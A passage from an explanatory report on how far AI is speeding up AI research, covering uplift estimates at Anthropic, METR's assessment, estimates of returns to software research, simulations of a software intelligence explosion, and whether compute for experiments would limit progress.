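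The eightfold rise in lines of code at Anthropic may overstate how much AI helps. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, and allowing for that lowers Kwa's estimate of uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write, sometimes for fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

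### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. In Greenblatt's rough formula, the pace of AI research is labour acceleration raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. With the same chips, a fourfold acceleration of labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. So the overall pace is:

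(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.8

To double the pace of AI progress, labour has to go about 5.3 times as fast.

Anthropic's view was very different. In the system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Since its staff had reported about 4, that suggests about 40. The gap comes down largely to the exponent on labour, which Greenblatt thought could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Keeping the rest of his formula gives:

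| Exponent on labour | Labour acceleration that doubles AI progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 39 times |

Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require only about an eightfold speed-up. He allowed that the poll might be too vague to measure labour acceleration, so a reading of 40 might not mean a fortyfold speed-up. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method. But a low exponent isn't absurd, since Kwa's own eight-parameter model has 0.2 in the middle of its range, which would require nearly a hundredfold increase in labour. Some of that difference may come from counting extra workers instead of faster ones.

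This exponent matters at least as much for takeoff as for arrival, because it also affects how much a huge AI workforce could achieve without more chips. But today's value may not hold for a workforce that large, and Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

### How much has progress sped up at Anthropic?

Another approach, which METR took in its November 2026 assessment, is to start with the pace of progress and ask how much of it AI explains. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

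The estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's chart is also consistent with a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On that reading, much of the year's gain won't recur.

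METR's investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. This lets us check the conversions above. If the pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Greenblatt's formula gives a labour acceleration of about 3.8 for that pace. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives about 2. Kwa's 2.5 for the spring lies between these two results, and the models have improved since, so the measurements fit together reasonably well.

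They fit Anthropic's April view much less well. With an exponent of 0.25, a pace of 1.7 would require labour to go about 19 times as fast, far more than its staff reported. Either labour counts for more than Anthropic thought, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or AI helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as choosing better experiments.

Anthropic's estimate of the pace of its research has also risen. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed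 much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research.

### When does acceleration sustain itself?

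Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing:

(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Their product measures the strength of the feedback loop. If a 1% gain in efficiency produces a further gain of more than 1% through this loop, progress accelerates by itself.

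Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research, r, equal to 1. They use 6.5 for capability's response to efficiency, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

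They estimate that uplift actually rises by about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift has since risen to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll, each point raised it by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would add a little over half a doubling of research effort, compared with the full doubling expected once AI does all the research.

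Even 9% is probably too high as an average, since the poll measured only labour and research also needs experiments. Using Kwa's uplift of 2.5 lowers the response to about 6% a point, and applying Greenblatt's exponent lowers it further to about 3%. The response may have risen recently, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, but the code figures give only modest support for that. Kwa's formula implies an uplift of 1.6 at the end of 2025 and 2.8 in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's best model went from about 153 to 161 on its own index. This gives a response of about 7% a point for labour alone, but the estimate rests on one pair of models.

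The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2 and lower the threshold to about 7%. A response of 9% would exceed that. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and software efficiency isn't keeping up, r is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR call the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

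A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With the central values, the three terms multiply to about 0.58, so each gain from more chips or staff leads to a further gain 0.58 times as large, which leads to another 0.58 times as large as that, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.58), or about 2.4 times the original gain. AI could therefore more than double the pace of progress, and bring AGI considerably closer, even if progress would slow down again once the supply of chips and staff stopped growing. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would be consistent with this.

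### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI can speed up its own improvement without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become ever faster at optimising its successors while improving slowly at running a business or arguing a case. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them, and a shortage of good training data in those areas could reduce that benefit.

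AGI requires broad capabilities, so progress could speed up in narrow areas well before AGI and make it arrive only a little sooner. METR's November estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's staff found weak results on their own work, which suggests that the difference between such tasks and other work matters. But a narrow system might also discover something like a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make AI better at everything else.

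Even a narrow acceleration may not last. Suppose half the cost of training a model goes on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the cost only to 50.5%, a further efficiency gain of 9%. Overall efficiency can never more than double unless AI starts to help with the other process. While the early gains last, the feedback loop can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a forecaster might easily mistake them for the start of takeoff. Some processes also have natural limits; for example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

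Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. Anthropic's tests of how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these gains don't represent real training speed-ups and that their size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

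In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

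## What do gains in software efficiency tell us?

Extra research effort speeds up AI only if researchers keep finding improvements. Forecasters usually measure those improvements as efficiency, meaning how much less computation a developer needs to match an earlier result. The yearly rate of improvement affects when AGI arrives, because software is one of the two parts of effective compute. The return, r, compares the improvement with the research effort behind it, and it matters most once AI does the research.

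### How fast is software improving?

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected estimates of how quickly the computation needed to train a model of fixed capability falls. The estimates come from two studies led by Ho, one by Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Scher.

| Study | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
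| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

Ho's own best guess is that software efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes gains from post-training, the later stages of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The published estimates mostly leave out these gains.

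The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a long trend. One method picks a level of capability and tracks how little compute later models need to reach it, but this can give implausible results when it relies on only a few models. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year gives a more than 200-million-fold improvement.

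Statistical models can use more of the data, but they need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled version of Google's BERT language model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The efficiency gain is much smaller if one includes the compute used to train BERT.

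The compute needed to run a model matters more directly for takeoff than the compute needed to train it, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that these figures also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and savings that developers get by spending more on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of software. It considers only models that anyone can download and host, whose sellers have little power to charge high margins, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about 3-fold a year, close to the lower estimates for training.

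### What does the rate imply for arrival?

Suppose AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute and training compute grows fivefold a year. AGI is then 2.6 years away if software efficiency triples each year and 1.8 years away if it grows tenfold, so the disagreement about software changes the forecast by about nine months.

Evidence of faster software progress may change the forecast date of AGI by less than it would if the compute requirement were fixed, because forecasters often infer the requirement from past trends. If software improved faster than they thought, past gains in capability also took more effective compute than they thought, so their estimate of the requirement rises too. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and benchmarks suggest that AGI is three years away at the recent pace. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold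 a year, and AGI requires 15³, or about 3,400, times today's effective compute. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the requirement is 50³, or 125,000, times today's level, but AGI is still three years away.

The rate of software progress matters more if computing power grows more slowly. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and software keeps its pace, the same forecaster would wait 5.4 years with threefold software growth and 4.3 years with tenfold growth. A high rate therefore makes the arrival date less sensitive to the supply of chips, provided that software progress doesn't depend on that supply.

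### From the rate to the return

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains the return with a toy example. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four AGIs write in four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling.

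Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, instead of three times as many. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

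The usual equation for this is:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

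Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. E is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

The same equation lets researchers estimate r from the years when people did the work. If efficiency grew at a steady rate over those years, E^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, or the growth rate would have changed. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore:

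r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so one can count doublings per year. A threefold annual gain is 1.58 doublings.

An efficiency rate on its own therefore says nothing about whether r is above 1. Tadepalli lists several ways to measure the growth of research effort, and they give very different answers for the same rate of progress:

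| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | r if efficiency triples yearly | r if it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI's staff since late 2022 | 2.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff combined with experiment compute | 3.2-fold | 0.96 | 2.0 |

With threefold efficiency growth, r could be anywhere from just under 1 to more than 5, depending on whose work we count as producing the gains. OpenAI benefits from research at universities and other companies, so its own headcount leaves out some of the effort, and effort outside the company may have grown at a different rate. But a count of everyone in the sector includes many people whose work has little to do with the best models.

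### Estimates of r

Researchers have estimated r in several areas of computing. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Whitfill covered three areas of AI in 2025, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The figures below come from these works, from Tadepalli's comparison of them, and from Chan and colleagues.

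| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas, with judgement | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, with hardware held constant | the same | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
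| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it. The only exception is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, whose range starts just above 1. The ranges are also of different kinds. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals and Tadepalli gives a 95% interval from simulations, while Davidson and Houlden got their range by dividing and multiplying their median by three.

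Their median depends on a chain of adjustments, which they set out unusually clearly:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
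| Software is nearer its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting estimate is a direct measurement of r. The first adjustment doubles it, on the reasoning that a better researcher is worth more than a second copy of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If better training only allowed more copies, the final estimate would be 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r separately, counting only the cost of running AI, and got between 1 and 2. That estimate does not include their later reductions for fixed hardware.

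Chan and colleagues give reasons why published estimates could be too low or too high. The estimates leave out most post-training gains. They may also undervalue capability, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. However, the estimates use data from years when computing power grew quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

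A reasonable reading is that r is near 1, with no strong reason to think it is above or below. This is of limited help in predicting takeoff, because small differences around 1 change takeoff so much.

### How quickly would progress accelerate?

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. The example uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long.

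To become ten times as fast, progress needs log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and start with today's estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives their total:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, software would improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year today.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the sizes of λ and β determine how sharply. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is hard to believe if they sometimes duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 instead. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 1.39, β must be 0.43, and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress would then take about 37 months to become ten times as fast. By that point software would be about a million times as efficient, compared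 with a few hundred times in the original example.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the sudden supply of AI researchers has already cut the doubling time to one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

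### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden combined the size of this initial jump with r in a simulation. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. They drew four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
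| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain in pace from more parallel AI labour (exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Remaining room for software gains, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They assumed that software and computing power had each provided half of recent AI progress. "Three years of progress" therefore means six years of software progress, since the chips contribute nothing. The results were:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
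|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results depend little on acceleration. If software kept its initial speed for a year, three years of progress would need a sixfold speed-up, which about 60% of draws from the assumed range exceed. Ten years of progress would need a 20-fold speed-up, which happens in about 17% of draws. Both figures almost match the simulation, so a forecaster who thinks r is exactly 1 could accept the one-year column. Acceleration matters more in the four-month column. At a constant speed, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21%, and the chance of ten years' progress would be zero.

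This makes the initial speed-up as important as r, but there is little evidence about how large it would be. Five AI researchers surveyed in another study gave estimates for overall progress ranging from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden also used a simple economic formula, which gave 15 times for software progress. They chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements.

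The simulation also needs a limit on how good software can get, since an r above 1 would otherwise produce infinite progress. Davidson and Houlden estimated this limit by comparing AI with the human brain. They supposed that training the first AI to automate research takes about 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times more efficient. Their range for the limit runs from a hundredfold gain to a millionfold gain.

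Davidson and Houlden think software could become four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. Software could have an advantage because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and because evolution had to build the brain from slow parts that communicate only locally. The estimates for these advantages are mostly guesses, and Davidson and Houlden warn that they may have counted some of them twice.

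In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered about a sixth of the distance to the limit, or nearly two of the 11 powers of ten. Progress then stops accelerating, although software continues to improve quickly for some time. If r instead stayed constant until software was close to its limit, progress would accelerate for much longer. The historical data don't show which pattern to expect.

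### Tadepalli's two conditions

These models put all of research into one number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

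With fixed chips and a fixed human staff, progress can keep accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two eventually limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to finish the rest. Without efficiency gains, a more capable AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all, so the company never gets a larger AI workforce.

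The efficiency condition is the ratio from the earlier derivation, applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, both as natural logarithms, which correspond to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold. Dividing them gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Annual growth rate | Weight |
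|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | one half |
| Computation needed to train language models | 0.99 | one sixth |
| Computation needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | one sixth |
| Training gains that don't depend on the scale of computing | 0.09 | one sixth |

The capability condition uses METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond any given length. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The calculation is:

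capability returns = (k × s × g) / ((1 − σ) × effort growth)

Here k, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, is 1.31. The horizon's growth rate, g, is 1.93 a year, and software's share of that growth, s, is 0.46. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61. The result is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. At that value, doubling cumulative research effort would raise the limit that human-only tasks place on research about 11-fold.

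METR's tasks provide limited evidence for this conclusion. METR timed people on only 96 of them, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours, the range that determines k. When Tadepalli included tasks as short as one hour, k fell from 1.31 to 0.52.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
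| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and in it people always do some share of the research. AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

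The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements would help. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Almost none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Learning the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty. This reflects the narrow range that Tadepalli gave this input, and doesn't show that horizons are irrelevant to takeoff. The simulation mostly used doubling times between 107 and 161 days, a factor of 1.5, while its range for efficiency progress covered nearly a factor of five. Capability returns were also usually so far above 1 that changes within this range rarely mattered. With the other inputs at their central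 values, even the slowest doubling time in the range gives capability returns of 2.8. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is near the fast end and gives about 4.1.

If horizons began taking 15 months or more to double, capability returns would drop below 1 and there would be no explosion in the model, however efficient AI became. Measured horizons currently double much faster than that, but efficiency growth is almost exactly at the threshold that determines whether an explosion occurs in the model.

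### Did the gains come from growing computing power?

Developers may owe much of their past efficiency gains to larger computers, which is an objection to every estimate of r based on those gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the previous decade. In these models, the tested improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho's 2024 study had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain individually, and combining them helped less than separate tests would suggest.

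The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The gain was larger when developers used more computing power. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models and kept growing with scale.

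When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the move to Transformers and a later correction to how developers divide training compute between larger models and more data. Both changes help more at larger scales. All other changes together improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or roughly 9% a year.

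This makes the measured rate depend on the point of comparison. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer, while computing budgets kept growing about fourfold a year. Researchers would see efficiency rise every year if they compared each year's best Transformer with an LSTM of equal performance, but they would see no progress if they compared it with the first Transformer.

While training runs keep growing, it hardly matters for AGI's arrival whether efficiency gains come from new ideas or from using old ones at a larger scale, because developers get the gains either way. If chip growth slows before AGI, however, these gains will slow too, and AGI will arrive later. The distinction matters much more for a software intelligence explosion, in which the chip supply doesn't grow at all. If only the 9% annual gain continued without chip growth, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would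 fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, and AI could not come close to sustaining its own acceleration. Dropping that estimate from the average instead raises the returns to about 1.26.

Davidson and Houlden had anticipated part of this objection. OpenAI had found that efficiency at a fixed level of image recognition doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI, using another method, had found that efficiency doubled every nine months. Davidson and Houlden used the ratio of these two figures to reduce r from 3 to 1.7. The new experiments would suggest a much larger reduction.

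There are good reasons not to take the 9% literally. Epoch AI notes that the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and those on LSTMs fewer than 10^17, while the conclusions concern models trained with 10^23. The relationship could change between those scales. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test better data, which Ho thinks may explain much of recent progress. Developers now filter their data heavily, write synthetic examples and spend billions of dollars on training material. Ho also observes that models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

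Falling running costs provide some support for that reply. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance fell roughly threefold a year, after allowing for hardware. But some of that fall may also have required growing training budgets, because a company can make a small model that is cheaper to run by spending more on training it or by distilling it from a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that multiplying training compute by between 10 and 100 can cut running costs about tenfold.

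AI systems doing research might also find improvements that work without more chips, even if people mostly haven't. Ho doubts that this would be easy, since people already had strong reasons to look for such improvements. But millions of expert AI systems could search far more thoroughly, and we can infer little from past experience about what they would find.

Earlier estimates of r often assumed that efficiency grew threefold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, which would roughly double those estimates. But he also concludes that they counted gains from scaling up as the result of research, which pushes r back down. On balance, he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question, though he still sees about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a single year.

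The objection is probably right that r with fixed chips is lower than the historical ratio. Most central estimates are only slightly above 1, so a modest reduction would put them below 1. The objection is a weaker argument against a fast takeoff in practice, because companies are unlikely to stop adding chips when they reach AGI, and so would still get some of the gains that depend on scale.

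## What could hold progress back once research is automated?

Estimates of r come from years when AI companies were hiring researchers, buying chips and gathering data at the same time. After full automation, research labour could grow a thousandfold while everything else grows at roughly its old pace. Progress would then be limited by whatever was still scarce, which might be computing power for experiments, judgement about which experiments to run, time, or data. Any of these shortages could slow takeoff, but it would delay AGI only if companies ran into it before AI took over the research.

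### Experiment compute

Researchers usually find out whether an idea in machine learning works by training models with it, which takes chips. How far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. The standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all equal to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1/(1 − ρ). Epoch AI once suggested borrowing an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Davidson works through the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a ρ of −0.4, which gives an elasticity of 0.71.

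Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and the chips stay the same. L^ρ is then 100^(−0.4), or 0.16, and Y is (0.5 + 0.08)^(−2.5), or about 3.9. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 0.5^(−2.5), which is about 5.7. However many AI researchers the company ran, research could never go more than 5.7 times as fast as today. Other elasticities give very different limits:

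| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The pace of research differs by only about a third between elasticities of 0.71 and 1 when labour increases tenfold, but by more than sixfold when labour increases a thousandfold. The elasticity therefore probably matters little for when AGI arrives, since AI's help before then is likely to be closer to tenfold, but it matters a great deal afterwards. A company measuring its own research output today would therefore struggle to tell which elasticity applies.

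The limits in the last column apply to the pace of progress before ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens once they do, with chips fixed and AI doing the research. If the elasticity is above 1, r above 1 is enough for progress to keep accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed staff of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

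At an elasticity of exactly 1, the borderline case, progress has no ceiling. But each doubling of labour counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research, so progress speeds up only if r times that weight exceeds 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this to figures for leading companies. Software efficiency grows at 1.1 a year, experiment compute at 1.3 and labour at 0.85 (all as natural logarithms), and compute has a weight of two thirds. Total research effort grows at about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. With the chips fixed, only labour can grow, and its weight of one third cuts the effective return to about 0.32. On these figures, progress slows down after automation even without a hard ceiling. Davidson thinks returns would be comfortably high enough for progress to speed up at an elasticity of 1, so the disagreement depends partly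 on how much weight compute gets.

### Can we measure the elasticity?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the fact that chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the two inputs substitute easily, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee.

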